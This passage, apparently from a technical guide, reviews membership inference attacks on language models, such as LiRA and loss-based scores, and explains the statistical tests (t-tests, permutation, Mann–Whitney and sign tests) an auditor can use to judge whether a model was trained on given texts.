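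In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) checked whether the scores work better under other conditions. They ran 4,860 experiments per score on Pythia and the Pile, varying the source, the text length, the model size and how texts were selected. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. Min-K%++ exceeded 0.55 most often, in 8.4% of experiments, and the number of such cases rose from 8 with the smallest model to 173 with the largest. The scores therefore work slightly under some conditions, but an auditor would need to know in advance that her texts meet them. The best threshold also changed with the source and the model size, so she could not simply reuse one from another model.

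### What a much stronger attack achieves

These failures could mean that the scores were too weak, or that pretraining leaves too little evidence for any score to detect. Hayes and colleagues tried to find out which by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had attempted. They trained over 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on C4, a public collection of web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and each of the largest was trained on about 50 million texts. Every main attack used 128 reference models, because doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

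In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter. According to a well-known scaling rule, this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

All the AUCs are above chance, so pretraining leaves evidence of individual texts. But none reaches 0.7, even though the attackers knew the architecture, the training procedure and the pool from which the data came. An outside auditor with less information should expect to do worse. The AUC didn't rise or fall consistently with model size here. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA detected more members at a given false positive rate as model size increased.

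Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members, only 713 were members. Half the texts in the pool were members, so random guessing would have found about 500. If only one text in ten had been a member, the same ratio of true to false positive rates would give a precision of 22%. None of the 1,000 texts could practically be extracted, meaning that the model would almost never reproduce them word for word when prompted with their openings. Training on a text can therefore leave statistical evidence in a model even when the text cannot practically be extracted.

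The final version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* adds an experiment on how much the verdicts depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data. They then attacked all 127 using the same reference models.

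The AUC hardly changed from model to model, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the verdicts on individual texts were much less stable. At a false positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of the members were flagged in about half of the models, and a statistical test could not distinguish LiRA's verdicts on them from coin flips. For 39.8% of the members, LiRA's verdicts on two randomly chosen models differed at least 40% of the time. The problem remained at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, where about 15% of the correct detections were of texts whose verdicts behaved like coin flips.

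This is a real example of the variation between training runs that Zhang and colleagues illustrated with their "bad" model. An auditor may correctly flag a text that she would have missed if the developer had shuffled the data differently.

### The record in 2026

Wang and colleagues found a way to get clean comparison data from any open model whose developer has published the order of the training data and intermediate copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Because the developer shuffles the data before training, the texts a checkpoint has already been trained on and the texts that come later are random samples from the same source. They took a checkpoint of Pythia from near the end of the first pass through the data and used the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers could not distinguish the two groups, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51.

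Wang and colleagues tested six scores (loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe) on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. ReCaLL measures how much a prefix of unseen text changes the model's confidence, and MoPe measures how the loss changes when the tester slightly alters the model's weights. The highest of the 30 AUCs was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.013, so none was significantly above chance. The samples were too small to exclude an AUC of 0.52, but a score that weak is useless on a single text. They did not test LiRA because they could not afford to pretrain the reference models.

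In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat better results on newer and larger models. Their benchmark uses OLMo 2 in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. It covers pretraining, mid-training (on a smaller set of carefully selected data) and post-training (which teaches the model to follow instructions). They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. They rejected candidate non-members if at least 20% of their 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. A bag-of-words classifier distinguished members from non-members no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.50.

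Zlib did best of 15 scores that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68. The plain loss reached 0.65 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. The best of three methods that learn from labelled examples also reached 0.68, but these methods did worse when tested on a different type of text. The AUC generally improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

The zlib score had an AUC of 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute these differences to the kind of text rather than the stage of training. Curated mathematics, such as the school-level word problems in GSM8K, was much easier to detect than anything else.

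Some of the advantage over chance may come from the overlap filter. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared much of their text with the training data, but a member can still have many near-copies in that data, which would lower its loss. A bag-of-words classifier can't detect this difference because it has no access to the training data. Using fifteen scores doesn't correct for a poor comparison set. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members in a version of the benchmark, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the best score's margin over chance.

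Rita and colleagues tried to obtain most of LiRA's benefit without training any reference models. They replace the scores of many OUT models on one example with the suspect model's scores on many similar examples that it was not trained on. These similar examples come from held-out data or from an image generator. They must be close enough to the original to be about as hard, but if they are too close, the model's memorization of the original also affects their scores. On three image datasets, the method clearly outperformed an earlier one that also needs only one model, and it closed much of the gap to LiRA.

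It is unknown whether this would work for text. Rita and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they mislabelled their test images so that the models would memorise them. The older neighbourhood score, which uses a similar idea, performed close to chance on the Pile. For web text, a tester would also have to make sure that the neighbours were not themselves in the training data.

### Why the evidence is faint, and where it is stronger

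In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training once on a document lowered its loss by about 0.022 per token. The difficulty of texts varies far more than that. Suppose the losses of different texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and training lowers every member's loss by δ = 0.022. The AUC of the plain loss is then

AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(0.031) = 0.512

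which is close to what Duan and colleagues measured on the Pile. A score can improve on this by removing some of the variation in difficulty, as a reference model does, but only the developer can increase δ.

Membership is easier to detect when a model trains on the same data more than once. Large models usually see most of their pretraining text about once, while many earlier successful attacks were on models that had made more than ten passes over a small collection. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on a model with 44 million parameters. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total number of tokens. For a model with 140 million parameters and only about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. After 13 passes, LiRA was almost perfect.

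A larger training set also seems to weaken the evidence. Duan and colleagues followed Pythia through its first pass over the training data and found that attacks on recently seen texts improved quickly in the first few thousand steps, then gradually got worse. They suggest that the model fits individual texts too closely when it has seen little data relative to its size, and generalises better as it sees more. But in Hayes and colleagues' experiments with a 140-million-parameter model, LiRA worked best with about a million training texts and less well with far fewer or far more.

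Forgetting also makes detection harder. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training tend to be easier to detect than texts from early on. A novel used in the first week may therefore leave much less evidence than one used in the last week, and an outside auditor doesn't know the order. Longer texts and texts with distinctive, uncommon words were also generally easier to detect.

The contribution of overlapping text is harder to measure. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier separated the same kind of filtered papers from members with an AUC of 0.78, so the filter had also made the two groups differ in vocabulary, which could also explain the rise. Overlap surely makes some non-members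 look like members, as Liu and colleagues' near-copy experiments demonstrated, but the size of the effect in pretraining remains uncertain.

Fine-tuning suits loss-based scores better than pretraining does, because a developer often makes several passes over a small collection. Niu and colleagues' good results on medical questions, for example, came from a fine-tuned model. An auditor checking whether a developer fine-tuned on a benchmark therefore has a much better chance of finding out than a novelist whose book appeared once among trillions of tokens. Curated mathematics data, which includes problems like those in benchmarks, may fall in between.

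## How skewed and heavy-tailed losses distort averages and normal approximations

An auditor testing a whole dataset will probably start by comparing the average loss of its documents with that of known non-members. Standard tests of such averages, like the t-test, assume that the average is roughly normally distributed across samples. A few extreme losses can break this assumption, and the auditor can then falsely conclude that the model was trained on the dataset more often than the test's significance level allows.

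### Why losses are skewed

Grammar and familiar phrases make most tokens easy to predict, but a surname or a measurement can be almost impossible to guess. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 95 of the 100 tokens in a text, for a loss of 0.223 each, and a probability of 0.0001 to the other five, for a loss of 9.210 each. The average loss is 0.672, three times the loss of a typical token, and the five hard tokens contribute 68% of the total.

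Skewness measures this kind of lopsidedness as the average cube of the deviations from the mean, with each deviation expressed in standard deviations. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same deviations, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 6 for an exponential one, and large values indicate that extremes are frequent or very large.

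Averaging within a document removes much of the skew. If tokens were independent, a skewness of 3 for single tokens would shrink to 3/√500, or about 0.13, for the average of 500 tokens. The remaining skew between documents comes mostly from differences in difficulty, for example between a standard licence and a badly scanned table. Losses may be nearly symmetric for a set of similar news articles but skewed for a mixed web crawl, so the auditor should measure skewness on her own comparison texts.

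Low loss is the evidence of membership, but it can fall only so far because a loss cannot go below zero. High loss mostly reflects hard text. It can count against membership, as with Carlini and colleagues' images, but never for it. In an average, however, a few very hard documents can outweigh many small reductions in loss caused by training.

Subtracting the suspect model's loss from a reference model's removes the difficulty that both models share, but the difference can have a long tail on each side. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) show that, with an image classifier, the subtraction gave about half of the high-loss non-members much higher membership scores, some above 7. An image with a loss of 1.5 under the suspect model and 8.5 under the reference models would score 7, although a loss of 1.5 already suggests that it is a non-member. Such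 scores force up the threshold, as the boilerplate documents did.

He and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on both the raw loss and the difference. On CIFAR-10, it detected 5.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 2.5 times as many as offline LiRA.

### Where fine-tuning lowers the loss

Two studies from January 2026 measured such differences token by token. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 synthetic lessons. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model's loss from the original model's loss on more than 10 million tokens, half from members and half from non-members. A positive difference means fine-tuning improved the prediction.

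In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same with about 260,000 tokens from scientific papers. Their model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting them from left to right.

| | Pythia, members | Pythia, non-members | LLaDA, members | LLaDA, non-members |
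|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Skewness | 2.82 | 2.63 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Excess kurtosis | above 18 | above 18 | 82.9 | 89.1 |

About 1.77% of Pythia's member tokens were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. The variance must be finite if the model gives no token a probability of zero, because its limited vocabulary and context window then put an upper limit on the loss. Chen, Du and colleagues suggest that the variance could be infinite, but no finite sample can establish that. Even with finite variance, an average can be very unstable in samples of realistic size.

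The largest improvements were poor evidence of membership, since the right tails for members and non-members almost coincided in both studies. This is probably because fine-tuning lowers a token's loss dramatically only if the token occurs many times in the data. Such a token is typical of the whole subject, so it also occurs in non-members. In the scientific papers, the loss on the word "Background" fell by 0.671 on average, but the drop in members was only 0.97 times the drop in non-members. For "Biography", the average drop was 1.040 and the ratio was 0.71. These ratios are rough, since the two words occurred only 25 and 50 times.

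With Pythia, members and non-members differed most clearly in the left tail, on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original did. Chen, Du and colleagues think fine-tuning moves probability towards the subject's common words and away from others, but that this shift is smaller for words in text the model had been trained on. The tokens with extreme differences were scattered through the text almost at random, so they did not look like memorised passages.

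### Counting votes instead of averaging

If the evidence consists of many small shifts, a score should limit the influence of any one token. Chen, Du and colleagues slide a window along the text, add up the differences inside it, and record only whether the sum is positive. The score is the share of positive windows, averaged over ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens. A single huge difference can change the sign of the sum in the windows that contain it, but the size of each sum doesn't affect the score.

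Of the four ways of combining the windows, sign votes had the highest average AUC at 0.835, followed by the minimum at 0.825, the median at 0.818 and the mean at 0.728. The median did nearly as well as sign votes, so most of the improvement over the mean probably came from limiting outliers rather than from using signs in particular. On the synthetic lessons, the full method detected 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and a version without sign votes detected 5.1%.

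Statistical theory explains when discarding the size of a difference is worthwhile. For large samples of independent observations, the efficiency of a sign test relative to a test of the mean is

4 f(0)² σ²

where σ² is the variance and f(0) is the density at the centre of the distribution. For normal data this equals 0.64, so the sign test needs 57% more observations for the same power. For a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, it equals 2 and the sign test needs only half as many. Chen, Du and colleagues put the figure at 2 to 5 for their data, although overlapping windows are not independent.

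Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead take votes from random groups of ten masked tokens, drawing 128 groups at each of 16 masking levels. Over six kinds of text, their method had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative. Adding the random groups and the votes at the same time raised the AUC by 20% to 30%, so the contribution of the votes alone is unclear. The best group size differed between the studies. On scientific papers, the AUC rose from 0.783 with single tokens to 0.856 with groups of 32, but on the synthetic lessons it fell from 0.834 with windows of four tokens to 0.702 with windows of 32.

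Neither score can be used directly as a p-value. Fine-tuning also improves predictions on unseen texts about the same subject, and the mean difference for non-members was above zero in both studies. Non-members' votes therefore may not split evenly between positive and negative, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume they do. An auditor who tested whether more than 50% of votes were positive could accuse a developer whose model had only learned the subject. She has to estimate the usual share of positive votes from known non-members.

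### When a heavy tail predicts a successful attack

In some models, the upper tail of non-member losses indicates how much training has changed the losses of members. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, studied ten image-classifier architectures on four datasets. An image that is hard to classify has a high loss if it was not in the training data, but training on it can bring its loss close to zero. The member distribution then lacks the heavy tail of the non-member distribution, and LiRA best detects the images that training has moved out of that tail.

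They measured the gap as the share of non-members whose loss is above a threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed. This share predicted LiRA's power at a false positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, and it accounted for 94% of the variation between models. The calculation needs no reference models but requires the training set, so it is useful to developers rather than outside auditors.

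The relationship did not hold for language models. Dodd and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 524,000 web documents each. The losses of whole documents were nearly symmetric, and the distributions for members and non-members almost overlapped. The AUC of the plain loss was the better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that web text is so repetitive that training on a particular document rarely determines how well the model predicts it. Their result also means that heavy tails in token losses do not by themselves make a t-test on document losses unsafe.

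### What skew does to a t-test

Suppose an auditor knows from a very large comparison set that non-members have an average loss of 2.1. She computes the average loss of n suspect documents, subtracts 2.1, and divides by the estimated standard error. If this t-statistic is below −1.645, she rejects the null hypothesis at the nominal 5% level.

When the documents' losses have skewness γ, the actual false positive rate is approximately

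α + (γ / (6√n)) (2x² + 1) φ(x)

where α is the nominal rate, x is the critical value and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With a skewness of 3 and 100 documents, this gives 0.05 + 0.05 × 6.41 × 0.103, or 8.3%.

The error arises because the mean and the standard deviation are correlated across samples. A sample that happens to contain no very hard documents has both a low mean loss and a low standard deviation. The test then divides by a standard error that is too small, which makes the low mean look more significant than it is.

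The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds. By the same calculation, a nominal false rejection rate of 1% becomes 2.6%, and a nominal 0.1% becomes about 0.4%, although the approximation is less reliable that far into the tail. Adding documents reduces the error slowly, and the auditor would need about 4,400 to bring the 8.3% rate down to 5.5%. A two-sided test keeps the total rate near 5% but hides the problem, because nearly all of the false rejections occur on the low side, which she would interpret as training.

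The direction of the skew also matters. If the test uses the reference loss minus the suspect model's loss, high values are evidence of training. With the same right skew, this test rejects too rarely, only about 1.7% of the time.

### Comparing two samples

The auditor can instead compare the average loss on the suspect documents with the average loss on an equal number of known non-members. If the null hypothesis is true and both sets have the same distribution, the two averages have the same skew, and subtracting one from the other cancels it to first order.

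The hard documents still reduce the test's power. Suppose most documents have losses with a standard deviation of 0.3, but 2% have losses that average 3.0 higher. The variance rises from 0.09 to 0.27, so the test needs about three times as many documents to detect the same small shift.

The skew error returns when the sample sizes are unequal. Welch's t-test estimates a separate variance for each sample. With 100 suspect documents, 1,000 comparison documents and a skewness of 3, the first-order calculation gives this test an actual false positive rate of 7.8% at a nominal 5%. Collecting more comparison texts improves the estimate of the non-member average but makes the two samples' skew errors cancel less completely.

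Dependence between texts can distort a test much more than skewed or heavy-tailed losses do. Suppose a sample of 100 texts consists of ten chapters from each of ten novels, and the losses of two chapters from the same novel have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 chapters then contain about as much information as 18 independent texts. A test that treats them as independent rejects a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Treating individual tokens as independent observations has the same flaw on a larger scale.

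If the losses have infinite variance, the normal approximation has no basis, and its error may not shrink as the samples grow. When the two samples are the same size, one enormous value inflates both the difference in means and its standard error, so the test usually rejects too rarely. When the sizes differ, the error from skew may persist however large the samples are.

### Why no test of the mean is always valid

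Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, proved that no useful test of a mean controls false positives for every distribution. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution with the hypothesised mean, its power against any other distribution is also at most 5%, which an auditor could match by rejecting at random 5% of the time.

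The proof relies on rare, enormous values. Suppose the suspect documents have a mean loss of 2.0, and the null hypothesis is that the mean is 2.1. A second population is identical except that one document in 100,000 has a loss of about 10,000, which raises its mean to 2.1 and makes the null hypothesis true. A sample of 100 documents from this population will contain none of the extreme ones 99.9% of the time, and will then look exactly like a sample from the first. A test that rarely rejects for the second population must therefore rarely reject for the first. Making the extreme values rarer and larger brings this limit on the test's power as close to 5% as one likes.

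No real document has an average loss of 10,000, but a test that assumes a more realistic limit can still have little power. If 1% of documents could have a loss of 12, the mean would again be 2.1, and a sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time. A test at the 0.05 level that allows for this possibility can have a power of at most 0.05/0.37, or about 14%. To do better, the auditor has to assume something about the tail or test something other than the mean, such as whether two sets of scores have the same distribution, which rank and permutation tests check.

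### Repairs that change the question

Most remedies for extreme losses replace the mean with another quantity.

| Repair | What the auditor then compares |
|---|---|
| Logarithms | Geometric means, which depend on proportional changes |
| Trimming | Averages of the middle documents, without a fixed share at each end |
| Clipping | Averages in which every loss above a limit counts as the limit |
| Median | The losses of the middle documents |
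| Bootstrap | Still the means, with an error distribution estimated from the sample |

Taking logarithms can reverse the result, because averaging logged losses compares geometric means instead of arithmetic means. If half the suspect documents have a loss of 1.0 and half have a loss of 4.0, their arithmetic mean is 2.5 and their geometric mean is 2.0. Comparison documents that all have a loss of 2.3 then have a lower arithmetic mean than the suspect documents but a higher geometric mean. Logarithms also create a new long tail near zero. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 4 to 2, so boilerplate with very low loss can dominate the comparison.

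Trimming limits the effect of hard documents with very high losses, but it may also discard the low losses that are evidence of training. If 5% of a collection are members with unusually low losses, removing the lowest 10% could remove all of them. An ordinary t-test on the remaining documents is also invalid, because their standard deviation understates the uncertainty of the trimmed mean. The median can also miss this evidence, because it barely moves when only a small minority of the documents are members.

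Clipping keeps every document but limits how much hard ones can raise the average loss. It also gives the losses a known range, which allows a valid test of the clipped mean when documents are independent. The test can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded values. With a limit of 4 and 100 documents, the inequality guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5% if the auditor requires a mean at least 0.49 below the null value. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training once on a document lowered its loss by only 0.022. The auditor would need about 50,000 documents to reduce the required margin to that size.

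The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed documents, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. Recalculating the full t-statistic, including its standard error, corrects most of the skew error in large samples of independent documents with finite variance. But the bootstrap cannot draw a document missing from the original sample. In the example with losses of 12, 37% of original samples contain no extreme documents, so the bootstrap would have no information about them.

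The auditor must choose the repair, and any limit it uses, before she sees which scores belong to the suspect set. Suppose ten suspect documents have an average loss of 2.4, because one of them has a loss of 8, and the comparison average is 2.2. If she now decides to clip losses at 4, the suspect average falls to 2.0, which appears to support her accusation. If the extreme document had been in the comparison set, she might have seen no reason to clip. Each limit could be reasonable on its own, but choosing between them based on the result raises the false positive rate. She can safely choose a limit using separate non-members and then apply it to both sets.

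### LiRA's normal fit

LiRA avoids the skew between documents by fitting its normal distributions separately for each text, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes. Carlini and colleagues assumed a normal shape so that they would need fewer reference models, since each distribution then has only a mean and a variance to estimate. With 64 OUT models, a rank-based p-value could never be below 1/65, or about 1.5%. The fitted curve allows smaller values because it extends beyond the observed scores.

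The classifier version of LiRA replaces the probability p of the correct label with its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), to make a normal fit more plausible.

| Probability p | Loss | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.595 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.907 |

Confident predictions all have losses close to zero, and the logit transformation spreads them out. Both Rita and colleagues and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describe the transformed scores as approximately normal. For ordinary text, the transformation would change little. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.135, whose logit is −1.86, close to the negated loss of −2.

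A normal curve can fit scores well in the middle and poorly in the tail. Under a normal distribution, a score exceeds the mean by 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time. Under a double-exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, this happens 0.63% of the time, so an auditor who trusted the normal curve would make about six times as many false accusations as she reported. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, also assume a shape, modeling a classifier's whole set of probabilities with Dirichlet distributions, which describe random probabilities that sum to one.

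How much a poor fit matters depends on how the auditor uses the result. If she sets the threshold for LiRA's scores using known non-members that are exchangeable with the suspect text, a poor fit reduces power but does not raise the false positive rate. If she reads offline LiRA's Λ(x) directly as a p-value, the error rate depends on the shape of the score distribution beyond the scores she has observed, the region extreme-value methods try to model.

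## Rank and permutation tests

A permutation test requires no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution. The auditor computes a test statistic, then recomputes it after reassigning the labels "suspect" and "comparison" among the same losses in other ways.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose three suspect texts have losses of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1, and three known non-members have losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 9.0. The non-members' average loss is 2.63 higher. The null hypothesis is that all six losses are exchangeable.

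There are 20 ways to label three of the six losses as suspect. If the null hypothesis is true, each labelling is equally likely to be the real one. Only the choice of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 gives a larger difference than the real labelling. Two of the 20 labellings, including the real one, are therefore at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. If the largest loss had been 900 instead of 9.0, the p-value would be the same.

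The test rejects at the 5% level only if the real labelling ranks first. Under the null hypothesis, this has a 1 in 20 chance for any six losses, and therefore also on average over all the losses the auditor might have observed. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the argument to an experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and Fisher gave her four cups of each kind in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cups had milk first, so a guesser would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70.

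With ten texts on each side there are already 184,756 labellings, and with a hundred there are far too many to list. The auditor then draws m labellings at random and computes

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

where b is the number of drawn labellings at least as extreme as the real one. The added ones count the real labelling, which under the null hypothesis is just another random draw. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no two labellings, including the real one, are equivalent. If the auditor allows repeats, the p-value is slightly too high, which is safe.

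Many researchers have used b/m instead. This is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, but Phipson and Smyth's *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010) shows that it makes false positives more common. With 20 random labellings and a 5% threshold, the actual false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The estimate can also be exactly zero. In their example from genetics, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 labellings each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect, which no correction for multiple testing can fix.

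The statistic can be as complicated as the auditor likes, provided she recalculates all of it for every relabelling. *Excess Separability* (2026) trains a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to separate suspect from comparison texts, and tests whether it does better than a classifier restricted to nuisance features. Training a classifier adds random variation, so the auditor has to refit it for each relabelling. Because a linear classifier's predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, 1,000 refits on 1,000 suspect and 1,000 comparison texts take seconds on a laptop.

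### The Mann–Whitney test and the AUC

If one text has a loss of 900, that loss largely determines the difference in means. The p-value remains valid, but the test loses power. The Mann–Whitney test replaces the losses with their ranks. It computes the AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one suspect and one comparison text in which the suspect text has the higher membership score.

The example with six texts has nine pairs, and the suspect text has the lower loss in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Two of the 20 labellings give an AUC at least that high, so the p-value is again 0.10.

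For large samples without ties, the AUC under the null hypothesis is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of suspect and comparison texts. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard deviation is 0.0129. An AUC of 0.52 is then 1.55 standard deviations above chance, for a one-sided p-value of 0.06. With 5,000 on each side, the same AUC is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance and the p-value is below 0.0003. A score that is useless on a single text can therefore give strong evidence about a large collection.

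Using ranks instead of raw values loses little statistical power when the data have light tails. For large samples of normal data, the Mann–Whitney test needs about 5% more texts than a t-test to detect a small shift. For double-exponential data, which have heavier tails, it needs a third fewer.

### Paired tests and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

If each suspect text has a matched partner, comparing the two removes much of the variation in difficulty. The sign test counts the pairs in which the suspect text has the lower loss. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the pairs by the size of the difference, so large differences count for more.

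Suppose the suspect text has the lower loss in eight of ten pairs. The sign test gives a p-value of 56/1024, or 0.055. The signed-rank test gives 5/1024, or 0.005, if the other two pairs have the smallest differences, and 0.22 if they have the largest. The signed-rank test is therefore more sensitive when the suspect text's loss is consistently much lower, while the sign test is safer when a few pairs have extreme differences for reasons unrelated to training.

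| Test | Data | What it detects | Condition under the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | Two separate samples | Higher scores in one sample | All scores are exchangeable |
| Sign | Matched pairs | Which text usually scores higher | Each text in a pair is equally likely to score higher |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Matched pairs | The same, with more weight on large differences | Differences are symmetric around zero |
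| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Two separate samples | Any difference between the distributions | All scores are exchangeable |

If a coin flip decided which text of each pair went into the training data, as in the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the conditions for the paired tests hold exactly. The conditions usually fail if the auditor pairs a text's loss before fine-tuning with its loss afterwards, because fine-tuning lowers the loss on non-members too.

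The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the two samples. It can detect a difference in spread that leaves the AUC at 0.5, but it is less sensitive to a small shift. If two normal distributions are shifted enough to give an AUC of 0.52, the largest gap between their true curves is only 0.028. With 1,000 texts on each side, the observed gap must reach 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. The energy test, which also tests for differences of any kind, uses distances between scores.

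Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in CatShift, a method for models that return only text. They fine-tune the model on part of the suspect dataset through the vendor's interface. For each passage they test from the rest, they measure how similar the model's completion before fine-tuning is to its completion afterward. They expect fine-tuning to change the completions more if the model had already trained on the dataset, so they test whether the similarities differ from those for data known not to be in the training set.

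CatShift was tested on 22 parts of the Pile, using the training portion of each as a member set and the validation portion as a non-member set. At a threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of the 22 member sets for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and wrongly flagged none of the 22 non-member sets. Zero errors in 22 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 13%. Detection was worst on scientific papers, possibly because their subjects and styles vary. Two GPT-Neo models produced false positives, most often on Project Gutenberg books.

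For GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for member books from BookMIA and 0.711 for non-member books, at a cost of about $156 per dataset. This result is much harder to interpret because members and non-members in BookMIA also differ in vocabulary, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any difference between the two sets of similarities, in either direction.

### What a rejection means

Ranks remove the effect of the tails but not of a distribution shift. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ran a permutation test with 199 random labellings on six combinations of model and text source. When they drew the audited texts only from non-members, the test rejected 0.9% to 4.5% of the time at a nominal 5% level. But their members and non-members came from different collections, and a classifier using only the text separated them with an AUC of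 0.95. The low false positive rate therefore applies only when the audited texts come from the same pool as the comparison texts. A developer whose suspect texts came from the other collection could still be wrongly accused of training on them.

A permutation test also rejects for differences other than the one the auditor has in mind. Suppose she compares 100 suspect documents with 1,000 non-members. Both groups have the same average loss, but the standard deviation is 0.6 for the suspect documents, which include both code and poetry, and 0.3 for the non-members. The true variance of the difference in means is

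0.6²/100 + 0.3²/1000 = 0.0037

Shuffling the labels mixes the two groups. In large samples, Ritzwoller and colleagues show, this has the effect of swapping the sample sizes:

0.6²/1000 + 0.3²/100 = 0.0013

The permutation test therefore underestimates how much the difference varies by chance. A one-sided test at a nominal 5% level would reject about 17% of the time, although the means are equal. These rejections are correct if the null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, but they are not evidence of unusually low losses. The permutation variance matches the true variance of the difference if the groups have equal sizes or equal spreads. The Mann–Whitney test can also reject too often when the true AUC is 0.5 but the distributions differ.

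A studentised permutation test reduces this error. For every labelling, the auditor divides the difference in means by its standard error, estimating each group's variance separately as in Welch's t-test. In large samples, this statistic has nearly the same distribution whatever the two groups' spreads, so shuffling the labels no longer distorts it. Chung and Romano (2013) developed the general method in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*. The test is still exact if the two distributions are identical, and approximately valid if only the means are equal.

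Ritzwoller and colleagues checked this on the earnings of 50,742 people, which they adjusted so that men and women had the same average. In samples of 100 people with varying shares of men, the ordinary test rejected too often, while the studentised test rejected at close to the nominal rate. With few texts and very skewed losses, the approximation could be much worse. Studentising cannot correct a real difference in means that has nothing to do with training.

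Dependence between texts, such as chapters of the same novel, is easier to handle. The auditor should keep each novel's chapters together when she shuffles the labels. With 20 novels, half of them suspect, there are still 184,756 possible labellings, which is enough for the test. Shihab and colleagues likewise count each original document or benchmark question once, however many excerpts or repeated answers it yields.

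### Testing a single text

The auditor who ranked one novel among 99 manuscripts was also running a permutation test, with a single suspect text. Statisticians use the term "conformal p-value" for a p-value based on the rank of one score among comparison scores.

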